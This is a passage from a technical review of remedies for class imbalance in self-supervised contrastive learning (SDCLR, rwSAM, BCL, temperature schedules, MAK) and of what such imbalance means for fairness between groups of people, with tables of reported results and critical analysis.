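5. Update the weights. The two copies share the unmarked weights, so both views affect them. The marked weights change only through the full encoder.
6. Choose the smallest weights afresh at the next epoch, so that a weight set to zero in one epoch can return in another. After training, keep the full encoder.

If the encoder has learned an image well, pruning barely changes the image's representation, and the loss is about the same as in SimCLR. Otherwise, the representations of the two views are further apart and the loss is higher. The loss then pulls them together with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the other view's share of the sum in SimCLR's denominator.

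Suppose a batch has 512 images, the temperature is 0.1, and every negative has a similarity of 0 to the view. If pruning leaves an airplane with a similarity of 0.85 to its partner and a truck with 0.6, then 1 − p is 0.17 for the airplane and 0.72 for the truck, so the truck's pull is about four times as strong. At a temperature of 0.5, both values exceed 0.99, so the difference almost disappears. How much SDCLR favours rare images therefore depends on the temperature as well as the pruning.

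The table gives accuracy with SimCLR, then with SDCLR, after pretraining on the same long-tailed data.

| Dataset | Labels for the probe | Many | Few | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | all | 78.18 → 86.44 | 71.37 → 76.23 | 75.55 → 82.00 | 6.81 → 10.21 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 1% | 76.07 → 76.57 | 54.21 → 62.79 | 67.08 → 70.47 | 21.86 → 13.78 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | all | 50.10 → 58.54 | 43.36 → 52.10 | 47.11 → 55.48 | 6.74 → 6.44 |
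| CIFAR-100-LT | 1% | 30.72 → 29.72 | 15.99 → 20.55 | 22.96 → 25.27 | 14.73 → 9.17 |
| ImageNet-100-LT | all | 69.54 → 70.10 | 59.69 → 60.92 | 65.46 → 66.48 | 9.85 → 9.18 |
| ImageNet-100-LT | 1% | 48.36 → 48.31 | 35.23 → 36.46 | 42.16 → 42.38 | 13.13 → 11.85 |

Rare classes gain in every row. With few labels, they gain much more than common ones, and the gap between the two shrinks by more than a third on both CIFAR datasets. But with all the labels on CIFAR-10-LT, common classes gain 8.26 points and rare ones 4.86, so the gap grows by half.

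Jiang and colleagues nevertheless count that row as an improvement in balance. They compute the standard deviation of the three groups' accuracies in each of five samples of the dataset, and the average of these fell from 5.13 to 5.06. A standard deviation is the same whichever group is behind, so if a sample's rare classes happen to be easy and Few scores above Many, that difference also counts as imbalance. If each group's accuracy is averaged over the samples first, the standard deviation rises from about 2.9 to 4.2.

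It is also unclear how much of SDCLR's gain comes from repairing the damage done by imbalance. On CIFAR-100 with all the labels, SDCLR's accuracy on Few is almost 6 points higher than SimCLR's was after pretraining on the balanced counterpart, so SDCLR must be doing more than undoing the effect of imbalance. It also raised average accuracy on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 from 62.84% to 66.32%. On the few-shot probe on CIFAR-10, the gain looks more like partial repair, since SDCLR recovers 8.58 of the 17.26 points lost on Few.

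Two checks suggest that the choice of weights to prune matters. The test images whose representations changed most under pruning came disproportionately from mid-frequency and rare classes. When Jiang and colleagues replaced pruning with dropout, which switches off units at random, accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT fell to 22%. The dropout comparison is weak, though, because training with so much dropout often failed to converge.

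Fine-tuning the whole network on labeled data removes much of SDCLR's advantage over SimCLR. With the supervised method RIDE, average accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT was 50.56% after SDCLR pretraining and 50.01% after SimCLR pretraining.

### Why pruning might help a rare feature

Liao and colleagues analyse a related algorithm in the model where neurons learn features of different frequencies. The algorithm temporarily removes whole neurons instead of single weights, and it passes both views through the pruned network. It still updates every neuron, including the removed ones.

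In their account, a neuron that specialises in a rare feature has small weights, so pruning removes it early. Images with that feature then become harder to match with their partners. Their loss rises, and they have more influence on the next update. Theorem 3.2 states the result for the last stage of training. At each step, the component of a specialised neuron along the rare feature is multiplied by at least

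$$1-\eta\lambda+c\,\eta\,\epsilon^2\alpha\,\frac{\log\log d}{d},$$

where α is the fraction of neurons pruned, ε is the rare feature's frequency, η is the step size, λ is the weight decay, d is the number of features and c is a constant. For every other feature, the factor is at most

$$1+c'\,\eta\,\epsilon^3\alpha\,\frac{\log\log d}{d^2}.$$

The extra growth for the other features is smaller by a factor of about d, because features occur independently and an image with the rare feature seldom contains any other particular one.

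At the end of training, the range for the rare feature's strength no longer depends on how rare the feature is. The theorem also guarantees that at least about m/d neurons specialise in it, where m is the number of neurons and d the number of features. With 100 features and a million neurons, that is 10,000 neurons, the same as when all features are equally frequent. Without pruning, the guarantee is already below one neuron when the common feature is twice as frequent as the rare one.

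These results assume that every pruned neuron learned the rare feature, which limits how many the algorithm can prune, and that all the other features have about the same strength. Liao and colleagues suggest that with several rare features the process would strengthen the weakest first and then the next, but they omit the proof. The theorem does not cover SDCLR's setting on CIFAR, where the method removes 90% of the weights, far more than could belong to rare features alone.

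Their experiments give linear-probe accuracy without and then with pruning. The gap here is between the largest and smallest fifths of the classes.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.93 → 91.52 | 1.54 → 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 79.25 → 84.92 | 3.42 → 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 50 | 75.58 → 83.60 | 3.92 → 3.35 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 74.24 → 81.31 | 5.69 → 5.62 |
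| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 51.21 → 56.33 | 2.45 → 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 50 | 49.32 → 56.12 | 4.95 → 2.57 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 47.12 → 54.93 | 7.11 → 4.38 |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 63.21 → 65.12 | 8.47 → 7.21 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, pruning adds 6 to 8 points to the average but barely changes the gap, and each change in the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. Common and rare classes must have gained about equally, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem in which pruning strengthens rare features and hardly affects the rest. The CIFAR-100-LT results fit the theorem better, since the gap shrinks by more than a third at every ratio. Liao and colleagues do not report accuracy for the rare classes.

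The small gain at a ratio of 1 could mean that pruning helps mainly when data are imbalanced, or simply when they are scarce. Even at a ratio of 10, CIFAR-10-LT has fewer than half as many images as at a ratio of 1. Running pruning on the balanced counterparts would distinguish the two explanations.

### Sparse neighbourhoods and stronger regularisation

Liu and colleagues found that SimSiam overfitted rare classes more than common ones on a version of CIFAR-10 with five of each. Its loss on new images exceeded its training loss by 0.081 for the rare classes and 0.035 for the common ones. They therefore wanted to regularise the encoder more strongly for rare images, to keep it from fitting those training images too closely.

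Their guess at rarity comes from density. An image counts as rare if few others have similar representations, and its weight is

$$w_i=\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j),\,h\big)\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where K is a bell-shaped function of width h, so that only nearby images add much to the sum, and α, a different quantity from the pruning fraction above, sets how strongly the weight depends on density.

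The weights enter through sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly. At each step, SAM finds the small change that would raise the loss most, computes the gradient at the changed parameters and uses it to update the original ones. In the reweighted version, rwSAM, the weights affect only the choice of that small change:

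$$\min_\phi \hat L\big(\phi+\epsilon_w(\phi)\big),\qquad \epsilon_w(\phi)=\underset{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}{\arg\max}\;\epsilon^{\top}\nabla_\phi\hat L_w(\phi).$$

Here φ denotes the encoder's parameters, ρ limits the size of the change, and L_w is the loss with rare images weighted more heavily. Training still minimises a loss that weights every image equally.

The table gives average accuracy with a linear probe. The last column is for plain SimSiam on a balanced dataset with the same number of images.

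| Form of imbalance on CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | with SAM | with rwSAM | SimSiam, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five common and five rare classes | 84.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| exponential, ratio 100 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.0 |

Liu and colleagues write that rwSAM surpasses training on balanced data, but this is true only in the second row. There, plain SAM, which makes no guess about rarity, accounts for 0.7 of the 1.3-point gain. With standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points, it is unclear whether the guess itself adds much. Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for rare classes and no Many-Few gap. The nearest evidence is that the excess loss on new images of rare classes fell from 0.081 to 0.066, still well above the 0.037 for common classes.

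Density is also least informative about a rare class when the encoder has already placed it near a common one. Suppose 5,000 trucks share one point and 50 automobiles share another, with α = 1. If the points are far apart, each automobile gets 100 times the weight of a truck. At a distance of 2h it gets about 7 times the weight, and at a distance of h only 1.6 times, because the nearby trucks raise the density around the automobiles.

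### Loss history and stronger augmentation

Boosted contrastive learning (BCL), introduced by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization*, relies on networks learning common patterns before rare ones. An image whose loss stays high is therefore more likely to be rare. A single loss value is a poor guide, since it depends heavily on which random crops and colour changes the image happened to receive. BCL keeps a running average for each image i instead:

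$$L^{m}_{i,t}=\beta L^{m}_{i,t-1}+(1-\beta)L_{i,t},$$

where t is the epoch and β = 0.97, so a loss value keeps half its influence for about 23 epochs. BCL then rescales the averages to a score between 0 and 1,

$$M_{i,t}=\frac12\left(\frac{L^{m}_{i,t}-\bar L^{m}_t}{\max_j|L^{m}_{j,t}-\bar L^{m}_t|}+1\right),$$

which is 0.5 for an image with an average loss history. From a list of 16 further alterations, such as shearing the image or cutting out a patch, BCL draws one or two and applies each with probability M, at a random strength of up to M. Images with persistently high losses thus undergo more and heavier changes. The two views share less incidental detail, and the encoder has to match them by something more general.

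BCL-I adds this to SimCLR and BCL-D adds it to SDCLR. The results below use a probe with 100 labelled images per class.

| Dataset | Method | Many | Few | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | SimCLR | 48.70 | 44.02 | 46.53 | 4.68 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | BCL-I | 50.45 | 45.97 | 48.24 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | SDCLR | 51.22 | 45.85 | 48.79 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | BCL-D | 53.98 | 49.52 | 51.84 | 4.46 |
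| ImageNet-LT | SimCLR | 41.16 | 31.76 | 35.93 | 9.40 |
| ImageNet-LT | BCL-I | 42.53 | 33.93 | 38.07 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet-LT | SDCLR | 41.24 | 32.15 | 36.35 | 9.09 |
| ImageNet-LT | BCL-D | 41.92 | 34.07 | 37.68 | 7.85 |

BCL adds about 2 to 4 points on rare classes and narrows the gap slightly. SDCLR gains 2.3 points on average on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with the 8.4 that Jiang and colleagues reported in the original paper using all the labels, and the gap widens. Because the probes differ, this does not refute the earlier result, but it makes the size of SDCLR's benefit uncertain.

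On Places-LT, where rare scenes already scored highest, BCL-I raised the Few group's score from 35.62% to 38.03% and the Many group's from 31.12% to 32.27%. The standard deviation between groups therefore rose, even though the rare classes gained more than the common ones.

To test whether the guess about rarity matters or heavier augmentation helps by itself, Zhou and colleagues gave every image the same strong augmentation. BCL-I still did better by 1.45 points and BCL-D by 0.9, so choosing which images to augment more heavily helps. But BCL also raised accuracy on balanced subsets of CIFAR-100 by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about as much as BCL-I gained on the long-tailed version. No class was rare in those subsets, so the images with high losses were hard for other reasons. Heavier augmentation of hard images may explain much of the benefit on long-tailed data too.

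Too much augmentation can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy was 54.90% with one extra alteration per view and 51.68% with five. Five alterations left some images too distorted to recognise.

### Does boosted contrastive learning stop the shift?

Accuracy could rise even if the representations of rare automobiles still moved towards those of trucks, so Maity and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with BCL-I. They trained each setting three times and again measured the distance to the similar class and the accuracy lost when the probe had balanced labels.

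| Rare class | Distance ratio to the similar class, SimCLR | The same, BCL-I | Accuracy lost, SimCLR | The same, BCL-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.78 | 0.829 | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |
| truck | 0.832 | 0.897 | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |

A ratio of 1 would mean no shift. BCL-I removes 22% of the shift for automobiles and 39% for trucks. It recovers a larger share of the lost accuracy, 44% and 53% respectively, perhaps because the encoder learns better details for separating the two classes while still placing them close together. Maity and colleagues conclude that the method does not fully remove the harm, and that doing so remains an open problem.

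They ran BCL with its developers' code and SimCLR with another public implementation, so other training settings may account for some of the difference. The same test would be worth running on SDCLR and the other remedies, since most of the evidence for them is about accuracy.

Their theory suggests that the damage could be repaired by giving rare images more weight in the loss or by cutting the links between similar classes. In the block model, the extra weight would reduce the dominance of trucks among the images that attract an automobile, and cutting the links would remove the attraction between the two classes. Both repairs require knowing which images belong to which group, so a method without labels would need a substitute for that knowledge.

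### Changing the temperature

*Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) varies the temperature τ in the contrastive loss during training. The method applies the same schedule to every image, so there is no need to guess which ones belong to rare classes.

The temperature determines which negatives dominate the loss. Suppose an image has 10 negatives with a similarity of 0.9 and 1,000 with a similarity of 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the 10 most similar negatives make up 97% of the negatives' total in the denominator, so training mainly teaches the encoder to distinguish an image from its closest lookalikes. At τ = 1, they make up only 2%. The loss then falls more when the encoder pushes whole groups of images away from one another, which it can do using easy, shared features.

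Kukleva and colleagues argue that common classes benefit from grouping, but an image from a rare class is likely to be grouped with images of another class. To test this, they used the labels in CIFAR-10-LT to set the temperature τ to 1.0 for images of the five most common classes and 0.1 for the other five. This gave better results on the rare class they examined than any fixed temperature, and the common class kept the benefit of a high temperature.

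Without labels, their method alternates between the two:

$$\tau(t)=(\tau_+-\tau_-)\,\frac{1+\cos(2\pi t/T)}{2}+\tau_-.$$

With τ₊ = 1.0, τ₋ = 0.1 and a period T of 400 epochs, the temperature starts at 1.0, falls to 0.1 by epoch 200 and returns to 1.0 by epoch 400. The table compares SimCLR at a fixed temperature with SimCLR on this schedule. Here the few-shot probe uses as many labelled images per class as the smallest class contains.

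| Dataset | Many | Medium | Few | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 76.38 → 80.54 | 63.20 → 66.50 | 62.60 → 65.67 | 68.29 → 71.86 | 13.78 → 14.87 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 33.48 → 37.50 | 24.25 → 27.64 | 19.12 → 21.26 | 25.70 → 28.89 | 14.36 → 16.24 |

Every group improves, but the common classes improve most and the gap widens on both datasets. When the probe was trained on long-tailed labels, accuracy on the rare classes of CIFAR-10-LT rose only from 29.88% to 32.38%, while accuracy on the common classes stayed above 89%.

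In most of Kukleva and colleagues' comparisons, the schedule's average gains are at least as large as SDCLR's. The schedule also adds no overhead, whereas they report that SDCLR needs twice SimCLR's memory. Even drawing τ at random from a range helped. On balanced CIFAR-10, a schedule left the few-shot accuracy of MoCo, another contrastive method, almost unchanged (90.19% without it, 90.02% with it), so the benefit may be specific to long-tailed data. The schedule did rely on labels on CIFAR, where they used a labelled validation set to choose when to stop because accuracy rises and falls within each cycle. They recommend stopping 70% of the way through a cycle, which would make that set unnecessary.

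PMSN replaces the preference for clusters of equal size with a preference for unequal ones. It, too, makes no guess about individual images, but it does assume how unequal the groups are in size.

### Adding images from outside

None of these methods gives the encoder new images. If a rare class has too few distinct images, adding some is a more direct remedy. But useful ones are hard to find without labels.

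Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Contrastive Learning on Imbalanced Seed Data via Open-World Sampling*, start with ImageNet-100-LT and choose 10,000 or 20,000 images from a much larger pool. Their method, MAK (model-aware K-centre), works as follows:

1. Train an encoder on the long-tailed dataset.
2. Compute the contrastive loss of each outside image several times, with different random alterations, and average the results. A high average suggests something the encoder has not learned well.
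3. Measure how far each outside image lies from the dataset, using the nearest of ten cluster centres.
4. Put both measures on the same scale, and score each image as 0.3 times its loss minus 0.7 times its distance. Keep the best candidates, half as many again as the final number.
5. From these, repeatedly pick the image furthest from everything already chosen, so that the selection is varied.
6. Train on the original and the chosen images together.

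The first pool held 1.14 million images from the other 900 ImageNet classes. This paper's few-shot test fine-tunes the whole network on 1% of the labels, so its results are not comparable with those of a few-shot probe.

| Images added | Test | Many | Few | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | linear probe | 71.2 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 at random | linear probe | 74.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 8.5 |
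| 10,000 by MAK | linear probe | 76.1 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 at random | linear probe | 75.7 | 69.6 | 73.0 | 6.1 |
| 20,000 by MAK | linear probe | 78.0 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 5.6 |
| none | 1% of labels | 52.6 | 32.5 | 44.2 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 at random | 1% of labels | 56.6 | 43.7 | 51.1 | 12.9 |
| 10,000 by MAK | 1% of labels | 57.4 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| 20,000 at random | 1% of labels | 57.4 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
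| 20,000 by MAK | 1% of labels | 59.0 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 9.0 |

These are large gains for rare classes, and the gap also shrinks. Most of the few-shot gain doesn't depend on careful selection. Adding 10,000 images at random raises Few by 11.2 points, and selecting them with MAK adds only 2.6 more. The pool contained no images of the dataset's 100 classes, so the rare classes benefited from images of other things, presumably because the encoder learned features that they share.

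The original dataset has only about 12,200 images, so adding 10,000 nearly doubles it. Random images would probably help less if the dataset were already large. The pool's contents also matter. When four-fifths of the pool was scene photographs from Places, random selection raised few-shot accuracy on Few to only 38.9%, while MAK raised it to 42.6%.

Hoang and colleagues' remedy for long-tailed data also trains on outside images that do not belong to the dataset's classes.

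### Rare, hard or merely odd

Jiang and colleagues' experiments also show the problem with treating every difficult image as a rare one. When they chose outside images by high loss alone, few-shot accuracy on Few was 40.2%, compared with 43.7% for random selection. They attribute this to outliers, images unlike anything in the dataset, which also have high losses. MAK's distance term is meant to exclude them, and using loss and distance together raised accuracy to 46.4%.

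The same confusion can arise inside a dataset. A blurred airplane or an unusual crop may have a higher loss than a clear photograph of a truck, even if trucks are rare. In their work on SDCLR, Jiang and colleagues tried focal loss, which gives more weight to images with high losses. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT fell from 47.33% to 46.48%. They found no close connection between an image's contrastive loss and the size of its class, and suggest that the random alterations to images affect the loss too much.

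Averaging the loss over alterations or epochs reduces that noise, but a high average is still only a weak sign that an image belongs to a rare class. On test images for ImageNet-100-LT, Jiang and colleagues found that images of rare classes were almost twice as likely as those of common classes to be among the 10% with the highest average loss. Rare images would still be greatly outnumbered in a selection from long-tailed training data. For example, the three smallest classes of CIFAR-10-LT hold 2.2% of its images. If those images were twice as likely as the rest to be selected, they would make up only 4.3% of the selection.

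This helps explain why these remedies tend to raise accuracy on every class. They mostly emphasize hard images of common classes, which is useful but does little to close the gap between common and rare classes. The choice of remedy also matters, because augmenting a misidentified image more heavily does limited damage, whereas greatly increasing its weight could make the encoder learn mostly from noise.

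### Rebalancing a collection before training

With a large enough collection, researchers can discard common images instead of emphasising rare ones. DINOv3 did this by drawing a balanced sample across clusters of web images. The clusters replace class labels, and the training method need not change.

Drawing equally from every cluster balances the data only if rare groups have clusters of their own. Suppose someone divides CIFAR-10-LT into 100 clusters of about 124 images each. Airplanes fill 40 of the clusters, while the 50 trucks fill less than half of one. Drawing 20 images from every cluster then gives about 806 airplanes and 8 trucks, the same proportions as before. With ten clusters that matched the ten classes, drawing 50 images from each would balance the data perfectly but leave only 500.

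Scale removes the second problem. In a collection of a billion images, a group that makes up 0.01% still has 100,000 images, so a balanced sample can be both large and varied. A small dataset has too few images of rare groups for this.

Scale does not remove the first problem, because the clusters depend on the encoder that produced the representations. If that encoder was trained on imbalanced data and placed automobiles among trucks, the two would share clusters, and sampling equally from each cluster would leave automobiles as rare relative to trucks as before.

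## What do the findings imply for fairness between groups of people?

A small group of people can suffer the same two harms as a rare class of objects, but a group's size is a much weaker predictor of how well a model will work for it. In the one study that looked for the shift among people, biographies of female attorneys were slightly closer to those of female paralegals than to those of male attorneys. Comparisons with supervised learning have had mixed results, and in some medical datasets models do worse on the largest group than on a smaller one.

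### Classes of objects and groups of people

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the rare group was also a class that the probe had to recognise, so moving automobiles closer to trucks made the probe's task harder. Demographic groups, by contrast, are spread across the predicted classes. For example, some attorneys, paralegals and surgeons are women, and a program can predict occupations without identifying who is a woman.

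The direction of a shift therefore matters more with people. An encoder that places female attorneys close to male attorneys loses nothing it needs for predicting occupations, but one that places them close to female paralegals may get their occupation wrong. Merging groups within a class can still do damage when the class looks different in each group. For example, a skin disease may look different on dark and light skin, and an encoder that ignores the difference could miss the disease in the group it saw less often.

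Misclassifying people can also harm the people being classified. When a classifier mistakes a truck for a car, the mistake harms whoever relies on the classifier. But if a recruiting program classifies an attorney as a paralegal, the attorney can miss out on a job.

Maity and colleagues call the merging of a small group with a similar larger one "stereotyping", a term they take from Abbasi and colleagues, because it erases what is distinctive about the small group's members. For automobiles, the term is only an analogy. It fits people best when a shared trait such as gender causes the merging, so that the model represents a female surgeon by what other women in medicine do.

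### A gender ratio for 400,000 biographies

Maity and colleagues looked for this in BIASBIOS, a set of about 400,000 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, of which professor is the most common and rapper the rarest. Pronouns indicate each person's gender, and many occupations have far more people of one gender than the other. For example, 85% of the surgeons are men.

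They trained the language model BERT with SimCSE, which adapts SimCLR to text. SimCSE makes two views of a biography by switching off random parts of the network instead of altering the input.

Let D be the mean cosine distance between two sets of biographies, and let g be the rarer gender in occupation l and g′ the other gender. The gender ratio for occupations l and m is

$$\mathrm{GRH}(l,m)=\frac{D(l_g,\,m_g)}{D(l_g,\,l_{g'})}.$$

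The ratio divides the mean distance between people of the same gender in different occupations by the mean distance between people of different genders in the same occupation. A ratio below 1 is a warning sign, because gender then separates people more than occupation does. For example, if female attorneys were at a mean distance of 0.47 from female paralegals and 0.50 from male attorneys, the ratio would be 0.94.

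| Occupation (rarer gender) | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| attorney (women) | paralegal | 0.94 |
| surgeon (women) | dentist | 0.95 |
| architect (women) | interior designer | 0.95 |
| chiropractor (women) | personal trainer | 0.96 |
| physician (men) | surgeon | 0.96 |
| nurse (men) | dentist | 0.97 |

These occupations are closely related, as the theory predicts. Male models, female journalists and male teachers had ratios below 1 with many occupations, related or not.

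The evidence that scarcity caused this is much weaker than on CIFAR-10, because Maity and colleagues had no encoder trained on balanced biographies for comparison. If pronouns were left in the text, they would separate female attorneys from male attorneys regardless of how many there were of each.

The ratio is defined only for the rarer gender, but computing it for the more common one would be a useful check. If male attorneys also lay closer to male paralegals than to female attorneys, gendered wording would be a better explanation than scarcity.

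### Which biographies does the classifier get wrong?

Maity and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict occupation from the representations. They weighted the labelled biographies so that women and men had equal total weight within each occupation. In an occupation where 85% of the biographies are of women, each man's biography counts 5.7 times as much as each woman's. For each pair of occupations, they measured how much more often the classifier mislabelled women than men in the first occupation as members of the second.

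The clearest failure affects paralegals of both genders. Paralegals make up about 0.4% of the training data and attorneys 8.3%. The classifier labelled 66% of female and 61% of male paralegals as attorneys, and got only 14% of the women and 11% of the men right. This is the closest parallel to automobiles and trucks, because the classifier mostly mistakes a rare class for a similar common one. A check that only compared accuracy between women and men would show a 3-point gap, and the model would pass.

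The classifier was about equally accurate for male and female surgeons, but it tended to mistake the women for dentists and the men for physicians. Its accuracy differed greatly by gender for rappers, DJs and models. At least 85% of the people in each of these occupations have the same gender, so the accuracy estimates for the other gender are based on few people. The test set would contain about 400 rappers, at most 60 of them from the rarer gender.

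Reweighting the biographies helped only in part, compared with weighting them all equally. Balancing the genders within each occupation largely removed the gender gap for nurses but only reduced it for DJs and models. Balancing the occupations as well hardly changed the gender gaps, but it fixed most of the confusion of interior designers with architects and some of the confusion of paralegals with attorneys. The remaining errors may come from the encoder.

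The two harms also did not always occur together. Female attorneys had the lowest ratio in the table, yet the classifier did not mistake them for paralegals noticeably more often than it did male attorneys. Maity and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on the few features that best identify an occupation, whereas the distance depends on all the features. A low ratio is therefore a reason to check a group for errors, but it does not reliably show how many there are.

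### Are self-supervised models fairer than supervised ones?

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, report that self-supervision made models up to 30% fairer with little loss of performance. They expected this because human bias can enter through labels, which self-supervised pretraining doesn't use.

The study used three datasets of measurements from people: hospital records (MIMIC-III), sleep recordings (MESA), and phone and activity data (GLOBEM). One network learned from labels alone. Another with a similar design trained first with a version of SimCLR for time series, and then on labels with its middle layer frozen.

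Their measure, parity deviation, starts from a rate such as the share of people for whom the model predicts death, and divides the rate in a disadvantaged group by the rate in an advantaged one:

$$\text{parity deviation}=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{rate in the disadvantaged group}}{\text{rate in the advantaged group}}\,\right|$$

If the model predicts death for 8% of one group and 10% of the other, the deviation is 0.2, the limit of what the study counts as fair. The study calculates this deviation for the share of positive predictions and for four error rates, comparing groups by attributes such as age, race, gender and insurance. The table gives the supervised result, then the self-supervised one. A model that guesses at random has a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

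| Dataset | Prediction | People | ROC-AUC | Mean parity deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | death in hospital | 18,100 | 0.839 → 0.829 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| MESA | asleep or awake | 1,800 | 0.830 → 0.811 | no significant difference |
| GLOBEM | depression | 497 | 0.534 → 0.524 | 0.23 → 0.17 |

The 30% figure comes from GLOBEM, where both models are hardly better than guessing. Flipping a coin for each person would also give almost perfect parity, so parity means little there. Predictions for GLOBEM's users with disabilities were also much worse under self-supervision, with an ROC-AUC of 0.32 against 0.61, though both figures have wide intervals.

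The 13% gain on MIMIC-III is more meaningful but less certain. A plain average of the 25 ratios in the paper's appendix gives deviations of 0.26 for the supervised model and 0.25 for the self-supervised one, so the gain depends on how one combines the ratios. Some ratios worsened, including the ratio of missed deaths between insurance groups, which rose from 1.17 to 1.31.

A gap can also shrink without helping anyone. On MIMIC-III, the difference in ROC-AUC between the best- and worst-served insurance groups fell from 0.20 to 0.16. The score for patients on Medicaid, the worst-served group, went from 0.788 to 0.786, while the score for those who paid for themselves fell from 0.983 to 0.944. For Black patients, it went from 0.762 to 0.759. Yfantidou and colleagues found somewhat smaller differences between groups, but little sign that the worst-served groups did better.

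*FairSSL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2026) disagrees more directly. It compared methods that combine several kinds of data and concluded that self-supervision does not necessarily make such models fairer. One of its datasets, D-Vlog, consists of 961 video diaries, two-thirds of them by women, and the task is to detect depression from sound and picture. The results were compared between genders as ratios, where 1 means parity. The ratio for the share of people classified as depressed was 0.86 with a supervised model and 1.41 with the same architecture trained using VICReg, a self-supervised method. A ratio based on error rates also moved further from parity, from 1.17 to 2.25, but the ratio of accuracies improved from 0.79 to 0.95.

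The conclusion about D-Vlog therefore depends on the measure. It should not be based on the paper's summary score, which takes an absolute value and can rise again when disparities become very large. The method CoMM, for example, scores 0.47 against VICReg's 0.04, although CoMM's ratios are further from parity on average.

Cheong and colleagues also propose a remedy that aligns sound and picture person by person. One version brought the error-rate ratio to 0.89 and was 2 points more accurate than VICReg.

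The clearest result against self-supervision comes from face images. Ramachandran and Rattani (2024), in *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, trained small networks to classify gender in FairFace, a dataset built to be racially balanced, and compared accuracy across groups.

| Training | Average | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
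| SimCLR | 85.69 | 70.54 | 92.99 |
| BYOL | 86.07 | 71.47 | 92.25 |
| supervised, from scratch | 90.29 | 80.20 | 95.33 |
| their own pipeline | 91.09 | 84.15 | 95.08 |

SimCLR is 4.6 points behind supervised learning on average and 9.7 points behind in the worst group. Ramachandran and Rattani partly blame the small dataset of under 200,000 images, and self-supervision might do better with more. Their pipeline uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to predict 40 attributes of each face, and then draws together the representations of faces with the same predictions. When they added an explicit fairness constraint, average accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 82.69%.

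### When a group's share of the data matters

FairFace is balanced by race, so unequal shares probably don't explain the 22-point gap between SimCLR's best and worst groups. Other studies also suggest that a group's results don't depend only on its share of the data. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that baseline models almost always did best for Black patients on the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR, which has less than half as many Black patients as White patients. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that fine-tuning on balanced data made one model fairer and the others less fair.

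In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Accuracy on some groups was the same at every share. On others, such as skin images from a particular source, it fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning data contained no examples from that group.

What mattered was how far apart the pretrained encoder placed the two groups within a class. The measure, total variation distance, is 0 when two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose it is at most ε for every class, and researchers train two classifiers on the same frozen encoder with different group shares. For any group a, Alloula and colleagues prove that

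$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\;\le\;2\epsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|,$$

where Acc is overall accuracy and the primes mark the two classifiers. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the shares can alter the group's accuracy by at most 4 points. The classifier can learn what it needs about one group from the other, because the two look alike to it.

They tested the idea on two large chest X-ray models, one of them pretrained on images alone with DINO, a self-supervised method. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect. Balancing it by X-ray angle or procedure type, which the encoders separated more strongly, raised mean group accuracy by about 3 points.

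This supports the distinction between classes and groups. When two groups overlap within each class, the share of either hardly matters. But the experiments with these two models varied only the labelled data, after the encoders had trained on more than a million images, so they do not show what happens to a group that is rare in pretraining.

In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai tested fairness between groups more directly, using skin images. They pretrained each network on one of two collections with different mixes of skin tone, then fine-tuned it to recognise skin conditions. Self-supervised pretraining raised ROC-AUC by 0.065 on average over supervised training. The difference between skin tones in how often the model predicted a condition rose by 0.01, with a spread of 0.03, so fairness barely changed on this measure.

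Seth and Pai conclude that the mix of groups in pretraining matters most for fairness, and that including more images of dark skin helps. Their averages support this only weakly. For methods such as SimCLR, pretraining on the collection with more dark skin usually gave slightly better parity, but for methods that reconstruct hidden parts of an image, it gave slightly worse parity in every comparison. The two collections also differ in their images and diseases, so skin tone alone may not explain these results.

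### Biased content is a separate problem

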